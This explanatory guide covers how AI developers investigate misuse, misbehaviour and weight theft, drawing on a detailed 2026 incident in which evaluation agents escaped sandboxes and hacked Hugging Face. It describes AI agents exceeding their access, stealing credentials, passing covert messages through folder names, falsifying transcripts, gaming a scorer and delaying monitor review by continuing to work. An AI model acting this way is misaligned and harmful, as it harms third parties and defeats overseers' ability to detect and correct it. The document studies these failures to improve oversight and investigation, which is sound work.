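# How AI developers should investigate reports of misuse, misbehaviour or weight theft

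## What an internal investigation at an AI company is for

An internal investigation is a company's own inquiry into whether something it is responsible for went wrong, how it happened and who or what caused it. Banks and airlines have run such inquiries for decades, and companies that develop AI models now need them too. These companies receive reports that a customer has used a model to do harm, that a model has acted against its developer's intentions, or that someone has copied a model. A report can be any signal, from an automated alert to an email from a stranger. If it turns out to be true, or nearly true, the developer has an incident to deal with. One of the best documented incidents so far took place at OpenAI in July 2026, and it involved most of the difficulties that these inquiries face.

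### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, a model had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems. The sandboxes had one opening, which let agents fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

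Some of the tasks probably had no solution. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for another way to pass. On 8 July they began leaving each other messages in Artifactory by creating folders whose names were the messages. They also used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest count of participants in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack that followed.

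The agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. They had inferred that it might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. The next day that agent uploaded a dataset designed to expose secrets from Hugging Face's servers when they processed it. Other agents copied the method, and within hours agents were running commands on those servers. By 13 July they had executed code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, taken full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal chat.

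Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by AI agents. The company had called in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's network led its security team to investigate, and on 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

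Hugging Face investigated with its forensic specialists, and OpenAI with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and the safety research group Redwood Research jointly sent three people into OpenAI for a total of six days, on terms agreed beforehand, to study how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

### Misuse, misbehaviour and weight theft

Misuse means a person using a model to cause harm or in ways that break the developer's rules. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a clear case. A scientist asked Anthropic's model Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. Experiments of this kind can lead to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic said that the scientists it blocked had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their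 research. It banned the accounts while still unsure what the owners intended. Most misuse is more ordinary. The seven areas of harm in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) include scams, surveillance and influence operations.

A model misbehaves when it does something that neither its developer nor its user intended and that they would have forbidden. While investigating the July incident, OpenAI found an agent in training that had been given the task of publishing a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time from there. Nobody had asked it to do this, but the training process rewarded it. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers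 defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The third kind of report concerns theft of a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. For example, an engineer about to join a rival might copy a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one point in training) onto a personal drive. The developer can end most misuse by closing an account, but the engineer doesn't need an account to run the copied model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that people who have the weights can bypass the safeguards. He was talking about models whose developers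 publish the weights, but the same applies to stolen weights.

Misuse, misbehaviour and weight theft overlap. A model that copies its own weights to another machine, as models did in a laboratory test that The Guardian (2026) covered, has both misbehaved and stolen weights. An investigator who treats the case only as theft will search staff access records for a person. If the case is treated only as misbehaviour, the investigator may read the agent's reasoning but forget to trace the copy.

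It can also be unclear at the start what kind of report has come in. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wondered whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an openly available model with none. Either would have pointed to misuse by an unknown hacker, but an inquiry that tried to identify the guilty customer would have found nobody. The label on a report is therefore best treated as a working guess, and the early steps should make sense under more than one guess.

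### Stopping it, finding out, telling others

Companies tend to use "incident response" for three different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has tried to separate them. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes response, which contains an incident and repairs the damage, from formal notice to an authority and from the continuing exchange of safety information between developers, researchers and governments. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't treat finding out what happened as a separate job. Investigation appears under response, as something that outside consultants may assist with.

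Ending an internal investigation once systems are restored seems like a mistake, given what happened at OpenAI in July. On 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, responders discovered that something had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, removed the shared credentials, blocked the route the intruder had used and brought up a rebuilt copy. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The response was fast, but agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

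The responders had fixed a vulnerability without establishing why agents kept looking for them. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that the models had been rewarded for probing and tampering with their surroundings, and that this had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Patching Artifactory does not fix that. Incident response can get systems running again, but someone has to find the cause before anyone can judge whether they should be running.

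The jobs also conflict with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that rebuilding Artifactory "had the side effect of clearing the message board". OpenAI had preserved the old storage, but the rebuild removed the best evidence that agents had been talking to each other there from the live system. The leaders in charge had not understood that this was happening, though another team had seen signs of it in May. Two weeks later, OpenAI followed the old rule of copying before deleting when it removed files from the agents' outside storage account. Within a day, the Hugging Face credentials in those copies linked the two incidents.

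Waiting can also cause harm. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, broke out of a container to take over the machine it ran on, and created a new administrator account for themselves. Responders had to trace the alert to ExploitGym before they could stop the runs, so some investigation has to come first. Delaying any longer to investigate is hard to defend while the agents are still running.

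The sharpest conflict between containment and investigation was over the main model. OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off access for research. The model could then do no more damage, but nobody could put it back into the same situation, change one detail and see whether it acted differently. METR could not query it and had to work from records, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Locking the model away was plainly right in the first days, but it is less clear that OpenAI should have kept it locked through the middle of August, when METR made its last visit. Keeping it on a sealed machine with a few named users might have allowed research while still preventing damage. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that outside experts be able to run the models involved.

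Some of what a company tells others early in an investigation will change. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions". Hugging Face also believed that the aim was to cheat on the evaluation, according to its later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. METR investigated more closely and found a more specific motive. Many of the agents had worked out early on how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

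The difference matters for the remedy. Hiding the answer keys better would not have helped much against agents that already had the answers.

The Frontier Model Forum gives a general warning that a deadline that assumes a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports. That is a fair argument against demanding causes within days, but a weak one against early disclosure. OpenAI called its first findings preliminary and corrected them in public, and the harm from the error seems small compared with the benefit of warning other defenders in July instead of late August. Disclosure also helped the investigation, because the two companies connected their cases by comparing credentials, which they could do only because they were talking.

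### Why an AI developer is an odd place to investigate

In an AI company's investigation, the suspect may be the company's own model rather than a member of staff. This makes some things easier, because agents leave a transcript, the stored record of a run's inputs, outputs and tool use. It often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. One agent in July wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead anyway. Few human suspects leave such a record. But transcripts can be unreliable, and some of the July agents falsified parts of theirs.

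The amount of material also makes an investigation difficult. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which is more than three people can read in six days. Developers already rely on monitors, automated systems that read model activity and flag what looks wrong, for the first pass over such material, but OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. METR also used AI agents, spending roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, and could only spot-check the more than a thousand pages of analysis they produced.

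Those analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model's analysis tended to favour whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign of outright lying but was not confident that it would have caught any. Investigators would not normally let someone close to a suspect summarise the evidence, but here the alternative was to leave most of the files unread.

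Investigators cannot always use a different supplier's model. When Hugging Face gave commercial models its logs of more than 17,000 attack events, the requests were blocked by safety filters, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines.

The people who understand the evidence are also the people who built the system. METR depended on OpenAI's staff to extract the data and explain how they had selected it, and it spoke in some depth with nine researchers there. It describes them as forthcoming, and the data improved a lot between visits, growing from about 285 transcripts to roughly 1,300 after METR pointed out what was missing. Still, an outsider can check answers more easily than it can think of every question an insider would know to ask.

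The findings may also be trade secrets. Details of how a model was trained are commercially sensitive, but they are also the most likely to explain why it misbehaved. OpenAI redacted some of these details from METR's published account. METR accepted the redactions and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, they removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

A developer therefore has four choices to make before an incident, because it will make them badly during one. The first is the trigger, a condition that obliges it to open an investigation. This has to be fixed in advance because most alerts are noise and a tired engineer on call will usually have a reason to wait. The second is the investigator, who may be the security team, the researchers who trained the model, the lawyers or someone from outside. The third is which evidence to keep and how sure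 to be before acting on it. The fourth is whom to tell, how much, and how soon. Each choice limits the others. An outside investigator who arrives in the third week has only the records that survived the first, and a company that has promised to disclose within days will have to do so before it is sure what happened.

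## What should trigger an investigation

Reports reach an AI developer through many channels, and the people who handle one channel often don't know what has come in through another. In the summer of 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed odd behaviour by agents, a cybersecurity tool raised alerts, a server went down, and Hugging Face announced that somebody's agents had broken into its systems. Nobody connected Hugging Face's announcement to the other events until 20 July.

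Each channel also has gaps. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. They found that the system reviewed an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay the review by continuing to work. Between May and July, about a tenth of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that should have been reviewed may not have been. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses.

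Victims may not notice an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic initially reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything. In one test, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by searching its own records, which it did because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. Other developers' disclosures are a good trigger for an investigation, and following them takes little effort.

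Customers and outside researchers usually have only one piece of evidence, such as a strange login or an upload that nobody recognises, and can't tell whose model produced it. They need a public contact address that a person answers. Staff know more, but they will only use a channel if they trust that they won't lose their jobs for it. The developer should log every report in a single register with its time of arrival, since legal deadlines may run from that time.

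Triage, the first sorting of reports by seriousness and credibility, can then be quick. Whoever does it needs to know whether the activity is still going on, because stopping it comes before studying it. They also need to know whether anything crossed a boundary, whose system is on the other side, and whether records that the model could not have altered confirm it. Finally, they should search the register for earlier reports about the same system. This search would probably have helped OpenAI the most, although it looks like the least urgent part.

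### The signals OpenAI missed

According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a stray file to Artifactory, the internal package service, on 20 April. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch outside web addresses for them. Around then an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The first security incident in OpenAI's table of events is dated 5 July, 40 days after 26 May.

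This would have gone differently if whoever saw a run reach the internet without permission had been required to open a case that day and send it to the security team as well as the researchers. For such a rule to work, every run would need a record of what it is allowed to access, because some training runs did have limited web access through a separate cache and an observer could not always tell at a glance what was forbidden.

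The delay also affected the training of the research model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face. The model was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and OpenAI found that its training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents.

On 27 June a cybersecurity tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to an evaluation on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for this advice. A likely reason is that the staff expected agents in a hacking test to hack.

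There was no rule here that an alert should stay open even after someone has explained it. If the explanation is that agents have left their assigned area, that should itself be investigated. An on-call engineer should be able to stop a run alone but should need a second person, from outside the evaluation team, to let it continue. A pause on 27 June would have come after agents gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, but in time to prevent their first confirmed use of their own plug-ins to run commands there, on 29 June.

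OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, after an outage on the 4th and the rebuild of Artifactory. The leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the message board during the rebuild, though responders had described it on 27 June. It would have helped to have a rule that, before any restart, someone who does not run the evaluations must sign a written account of why the incident happened and attach every earlier report about the same system. Those reports would have included the one from June. There was also a new warning on 6 July, the day before the restart, when the block stopped three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service.

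The last missed chance came on 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the intrusion only as a customer. By then OpenAI had known for twelve days that its own hacking agents had taken over one of its servers. A sensible rule is that when anyone reports an attack by AI agents, every developer that runs hacking agents searches its own network records for the victim's name. A search that day would have given OpenAI a two-day head start on the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure on the 19th. The evidence was also easy to match. When the companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that OpenAI's Artifactory hostname had turned up in its investigation.

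Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs OpenAI missed and failed to act on. That seems fair, though "missed" fits May and July better than June, when the responders saw what was happening and let it continue.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

In June, the evaluation kept running unless someone made the case for stopping it. In August, OpenAI made pausing the default response to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. It now aims for its monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alert is for such a breach, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

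Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm if a real problem continues, and *C* the harm from a needless pause. Pausing is better when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *H* is 99 times *C*, pausing is better once *p* passes 1 per cent. On 27 June *p* was close to 1, because responders had confirmed the activity. Their advice makes sense only if they thought *H* was near zero.

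The rule works only if "false" means that the event did not happen. The event behind the June alarm did happen, but it had an innocent-sounding explanation, so a tired team could easily record the alarm as a false positive.

It also matters which alarms the rule covers. OpenAI describes it as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool. The company was drafting separate severity-based triggers for both model behaviour and security signals. These include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. Agents at OpenAI had done the first two by mid-May.

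According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra, its next model, that involves tools. The company estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

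By late October there was some evidence of how well this worked. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of review that lead up to a human response. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but the monitors' designers already knew what the July incident looked like.

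An escape in September was a better test of OpenAI's monitors. A model in training used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into network addresses, to get out of an environment that should have been sealed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models.

However, the October system paged staff around the clock only for frontier training, because false alarms were too frequent to do so everywhere. OpenAI limited alerts from other traffic to working hours and switched them off for internal use of Codex. It was still building a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes.

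Without round-the-clock paging, an evaluation could run through a weekend before anyone reads an alert. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 July and 19 July were Sundays. The alert on 19 July came at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The agents broke into Hugging Face between a Saturday and a Monday.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI had in November. It gives every research job its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. Once someone halts a job, the output stops within 35 seconds. A monitor can also trigger a halt on its own. Being able to stop one job without shutting down a whole cluster lowers *C*, and a lower *C* justifies pausing on weaker evidence.

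### What false alarms cost

The best figures on false alarms come from Anthropic's searches of its old records. The first, in July, covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff came across a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

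The four incidents involved seven runs in total. The first scan discarded 98 per cent of the material but still left about 1.3 million flagged transcripts for each of those runs. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 770,000 hours, or some 380 working years, to read them all. Five minutes is optimistic, since the seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

Even with a better first scan, most alarms would be false because real cases are so rare. A scan that caught all seven runs and wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million would still raise about 480 false alarms, nearly 70 for every real case.

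This is why a second stage is needed. If it wrongly passes one flagged transcript in a thousand on to people, they have about 9,200 to read, roughly 19 weeks' work for one person. If it wrongly passes on one in a hundred, they have 92,000, or nearly four years' work.

Developers can easily calculate how much extra review a lower threshold would require, but not how many more incidents it would catch. If Anthropic's first scan had flagged 4 per cent of transcripts instead of 1.9, the second stage would have had another ten million to review, and might have found no more incidents. The only way to find out whether a scan is missing incidents is to review some of what it discarded. OpenAI does this by sending a random 5 per cent of the traffic its monitors don't flag to the next layer. On Anthropic's numbers, that sample would be about 24 million transcripts, more than twice as many as the scan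 flagged, and would have only a one in 20 chance of including any given missed incident.

A second stage also loses some real cases. If the first stage catches 95 per cent of them and the second catches 90 per cent of those passed to it, the two together catch about 86 per cent. The losses may not be random. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, which worried the company most. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Later stages should therefore check evidence the model did not write. For sensitive work, OpenAI's last automated layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

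### Fixed rules or judgement

The best argument for judgement is that nobody can list in advance what agents will do. OpenAI concluded that their behaviour can take new forms that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In May the agents were leaving notes in files, but after the rebuild in July they put their messages in folder names, which a rule about suspicious files would not have covered. An experienced engineer can notice odd behaviour before anyone has a name for it. People also learn to ignore rules that fire too often, and OpenAI has had to limit its paging for that reason.

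The best argument for fixed rules is that the person deciding may have little evidence and several reasons not to act. An engineer on call at a weekend sees one alert. Stopping the run will annoy colleagues and waste expensive computing time, while any harm from letting it continue may fall on another company. The staff on 27 June had the correct facts but made the wrong decision, so more expertise would probably not have helped them. A rule would also have made their decision easier to check later, because a reviewer could see at once whether they had broken it.

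These arguments apply to different decisions, and a developer can use both fixed rules and judgement. The rules should require staff to open a case and pause the activity whenever something on the list happens. Staff should be free to use their judgement to add cases that are not on the list, but not to exempt ones that are. This will cause some needless pauses, which seems tolerable with a tool that can stop a single job in 35 seconds.

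### Harm or near misses

A company could decide to investigate only when someone has been harmed. Harm is easier to recognise than a near miss, and a victim may be waiting for a warning. Near misses are also very common, especially in hacking tests, where the task is to probe for weaknesses. In one case that OpenAI rated as low severity, a model found that a resource was missing and started logging in to other machines under its owner's name. It also tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed. A developer that fully investigated every such episode would have too few investigators left for the serious ones.

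But harm comes late, and often where the developer can't see it. If harm were the only trigger, OpenAI would have had little reason to act before the outage on 4 July, 75 days after the first stray file, and Anthropic might never have heard from its victims. A near miss often has the same cause as a harmful incident, and it happens while there is still time to act. For example, the model that failed to get into a colleague's machine was doing much the same thing as the July agents.

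Near misses are a better trigger, as long as most of them get only a small response. Developers can use severity levels to decide how much response each one gets. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran an earlier monitor on tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read.

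OpenAI's planned thresholds for training runs separate problems that need immediate containment from those it can fix during training or before the next run. For incidents in general, a scale could depend on which boundary was involved and whether it held:

| Level | What happened | Example | First response | Who may close the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone or something tried to cross a boundary and failed | The attempted logins to colleagues' machines | Log it and look for repeats | One reviewer, with spot checks |
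| 2 | A boundary inside the company gave way | Agents using Artifactory as a message board | Open a case the same day and pause the run | Security and safety staff together |
| 3 | An agent reached the internet without permission or gained administrator control | Artifactory on 26 May and 26 June | Pause all runs of that type and open an investigation | A senior person outside the team concerned |
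| 4 | Outsiders were affected, or model weights may have left the company | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Stop the activity, preserve the evidence, warn those affected | A senior safety committee |

Repeated incidents should move a case to a higher level. One failed attempt to reach an outside address is routine, but several after a supposed fix are not. Developers can use the same levels for misuse by customers, with the company's rules as the boundary, but they need a separate test for deciding whether to call the police.

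The last column matters as much as the others, because when an investigation never opens, it is usually because someone closed the report. OpenAI has said that its new protocol will specify who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders, under the oversight of a board committee. That review should be compulsory for the most serious cases.

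Whoever closes a case should write down the reason and what they searched, so that someone else can reopen it. Anthropic has needed to reopen its findings twice. In July it described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. If Anthropic had closed the case on the July explanation, it would have corrected the network settings and had less reason to look at how it trained the models. Staff found the fourth incident only because they were gathering records for somebody else.

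## Which unit inside the company should investigate

A case needs an owner, but several departments may claim it, or each may leave it to another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face could have fallen under either, since it was both a break-in and a failure of model behaviour. Under the safety plan, unnamed "response teams" look for the root cause, and a written review of the lessons is optional. OpenAI has since said it will add a protocol for misbehaving models to the safety plan and specify which teams must take part.

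Listing the teams is an improvement, but someone still has to be in charge of them. The choice matters because departments differ in what they can understand and in which problems they would prefer not to find.

### Five tests of independence

Investigators are independent if people with a stake in the result do not control them. No employee is fully independent of an employer, so independence inside a company is a matter of degree. Five questions about a case show how much of it there is:

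1. Who can open the case? If investigators need a manager's approval, that manager can prevent the case from starting.
2. Who can stop it? Managers seldom have to cancel a case outright. They can take away its staff, refuse access to logs or narrow the question.
3. Whom does the investigator report to? The person who receives the findings should not be someone they might criticise.
4. Who pays and promotes the investigator? This includes bonuses, shares and the power to dismiss.
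5. Do investigators judge their own work? They do if they trained the model, approved its release or built the sandbox.

Pay can matter long after a case has closed, which makes it easy to overlook. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The two sides dispute the reasons.

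The same department can pass these tests in one case and fail them in the next.

### Compliance and legal

Compliance departments check that staff follow the law and the company's rules, while legal departments advise and defend the company. Both know how to interview people, keep a complaint confidential and meet a regulator's deadline. They can usually get personnel files, contracts and staff email, but they depend on engineers for transcripts and network logs. The head of compliance often reports to the chief executive or the company's top lawyer, and is in a weak position without direct access to the board.

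The typical conflict of interest for legal and compliance departments is loyalty to the company as a whole. A lawyer who writes that the company was at fault may be creating evidence for a lawsuit, so lawyers tend to prefer narrow, confidential findings. Compliance officers face less of this pressure because their job is to find breaches, so compliance is better suited than legal to run the investigation. But either department may have written the rules in question. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the governance framework and has a say in what the framework's yearly assessment considers. If staff followed the framework and it turned out to be bad, OpenAI's lawyers would be judging their own work.

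The compliance team is best suited to reports about people, such as a manager who buried a warning or an employee who gave a customer forbidden access. It is also a good choice for serious misuse by customers, where someone has to decide whether to tell a regulator. It is weakest at interpreting transcripts. Anthropic needed two attempts to understand what its models had written about being in a simulation, and a compliance officer working alone would probably have accepted the first interpretation.

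### The safety or alignment team

Safety and alignment researchers are the best people to investigate when a model has misbehaved and nobody is accused of wrongdoing. They study whether models behave as intended and try to make them do so. They can spot strange behaviour in a long transcript, and they can rerun the model from a chosen point with one detail changed to see whether it still misbehaves. They also often have the transcripts and checkpoints already.

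The safety teams' reporting line is a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that the safety teams would report to the vice-president of research, whose job would grow to include safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). OpenAI made the change because it was training and releasing models faster, and safety staff needed an earlier say in how it built them. The news came out on 10 July, the day an OpenAI agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

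Having safety staff work alongside the training team probably helps to prevent incidents, because they can object before a run starts. It also makes them partly responsible for the run. Since July OpenAI has been extending its use of alignment reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training to discourage misconduct. If a future model misbehaves because those scores rewarded the wrong thing, the people who designed the scores will be best placed to discover this.

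They could miss it without being dishonest. Anthropic at first blamed its own incidents more on operations than on the models, an explanation it later withdrew. There is no sign that self-interest produced this explanation, but it also required the least of the people who had trained the models.

OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that it should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for these documents cover investigations of misbehaviour. An investigator's finding could now help decide whether a very expensive run continues, so the team that wants the run should not write the finding.

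Companies also restructure their safety teams, so an investigation that lasts for months needs an owner whose job will still exist when it ends. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for catastrophic model risks all reported to its head of safety.

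OpenAI also has a cross-functional Safety Advisory Group, which evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, according to OpenAI (2025). The group also oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. Leadership can override the group's recommendations. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade nine AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove that power.

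The group would make a poor case owner. It can only recommend a pause, and a case may concern safeguards it has already judged adequate. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident says the investigation went through the company's established safety governance, which includes this group. The group seems better suited to advising on how to respond to findings than to investigating.

### Security

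Security staff know how to trace an intruder, copy a disk without altering it and work out which account did what. They hold the network logs and device records. OpenAI lists approval by several people and detailed logging among its controls on unreleased weights, so its security staff should be able to identify who had a chance to copy them. They are also the most likely to be on duty when an alert comes in. The security department usually answers to a chief information security officer, who may report to the chief executive or to a technology executive.

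The security team built the defences, so when it investigates a breach it is partly investigating its own work. If the responders who rebuilt Artifactory in July had led the inquiry into the agents' next escape through it, they would have been examining their own repair. Security staff's background can also mislead them when the intruder is a model, because they look for how it got in and may not ask what in its training led it to try.

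The security team is the natural choice to lead an investigation of suspected weight theft. But security administrators may have wider access to the weights than almost anyone else, so someone from another department should check their records first.

### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI developer could set one up. They found little evidence that existing checks on developers went beyond particular technical claims to how the whole company was run.

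On paper, audit passes the five tests better than any other department. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes a plan that the board approves, and the department sits apart from the product and safety teams. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing it:

| Staffing | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company, and its secrets stay inside | Outsiders may doubt the findings, and auditors hired from technical teams may check controls they designed |
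| Outsourced | A quick start, tested methods and an appearance of independence | An outside firm has to see sensitive material, and may also be selling the company advice |
| Co-sourced | The company's own audit head brings in specialists, and can keep the most sensitive material from them | More coordination, and possible confusion about who owns a finding |

Some think co-sourcing offers the best balance. A young company can change its arrangement later. For example, Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its audits in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

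Auditors normally expect full access, which is dangerous when it includes model weights. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access. Generalist auditors would read policies, personnel files and finance records on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would see weights, test logs and the forensic records of security incidents in a clean room, an environment with no outside network and no way to export data. The company can also limit how long an evaluator has access and how many queries they make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the internal chains of thought of two of its models. If a company refuses all technical access, its auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

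Investigators can use the same tiers, but their job is to find out what happened in a particular event, whereas auditors test whether a control works. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding that a company's routine deletion schedule wipes incident logs before anyone can analyse them. Auditors would recommend keeping the logs longer, but an investigator would have to reconstruct what the deleted logs contained and find out whether somebody had let them expire on purpose.

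Auditors also work from samples. If a company approves 1,000 requests for access to its weights in a year and auditors check 50 of them, they have a 5 per cent chance of checking the one request that led to a theft. Sampling is a reasonable way to judge an approval process, but it will probably miss a thief. Auditors usually warn a department before they visit, whereas an investigator may need to copy the records before the department knows.

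Audit is also slow. The unscheduled post-incident review that the paper describes takes six to eight weeks. If it had started on 20 July, it would have finished between 31 August and 14 September.

Audit is therefore best suited to investigating reports about the process itself, such as a monitor whose alerts nobody reads or a team that keeps closing cases without giving reasons. It is also the obvious choice when a report accuses compliance or security. But it has a conflict of interest when an incident exposes a flaw in a control it previously approved.

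### A board committee

Board committees have more authority than any department, but their members are part-time directors who do not have time to read a million log entries. They can in principle demand any record, but they mostly see what management sends them. They can also have a conflict of interest, because they may have appointed the executives in question, approved the strategy and told the public that all was well.

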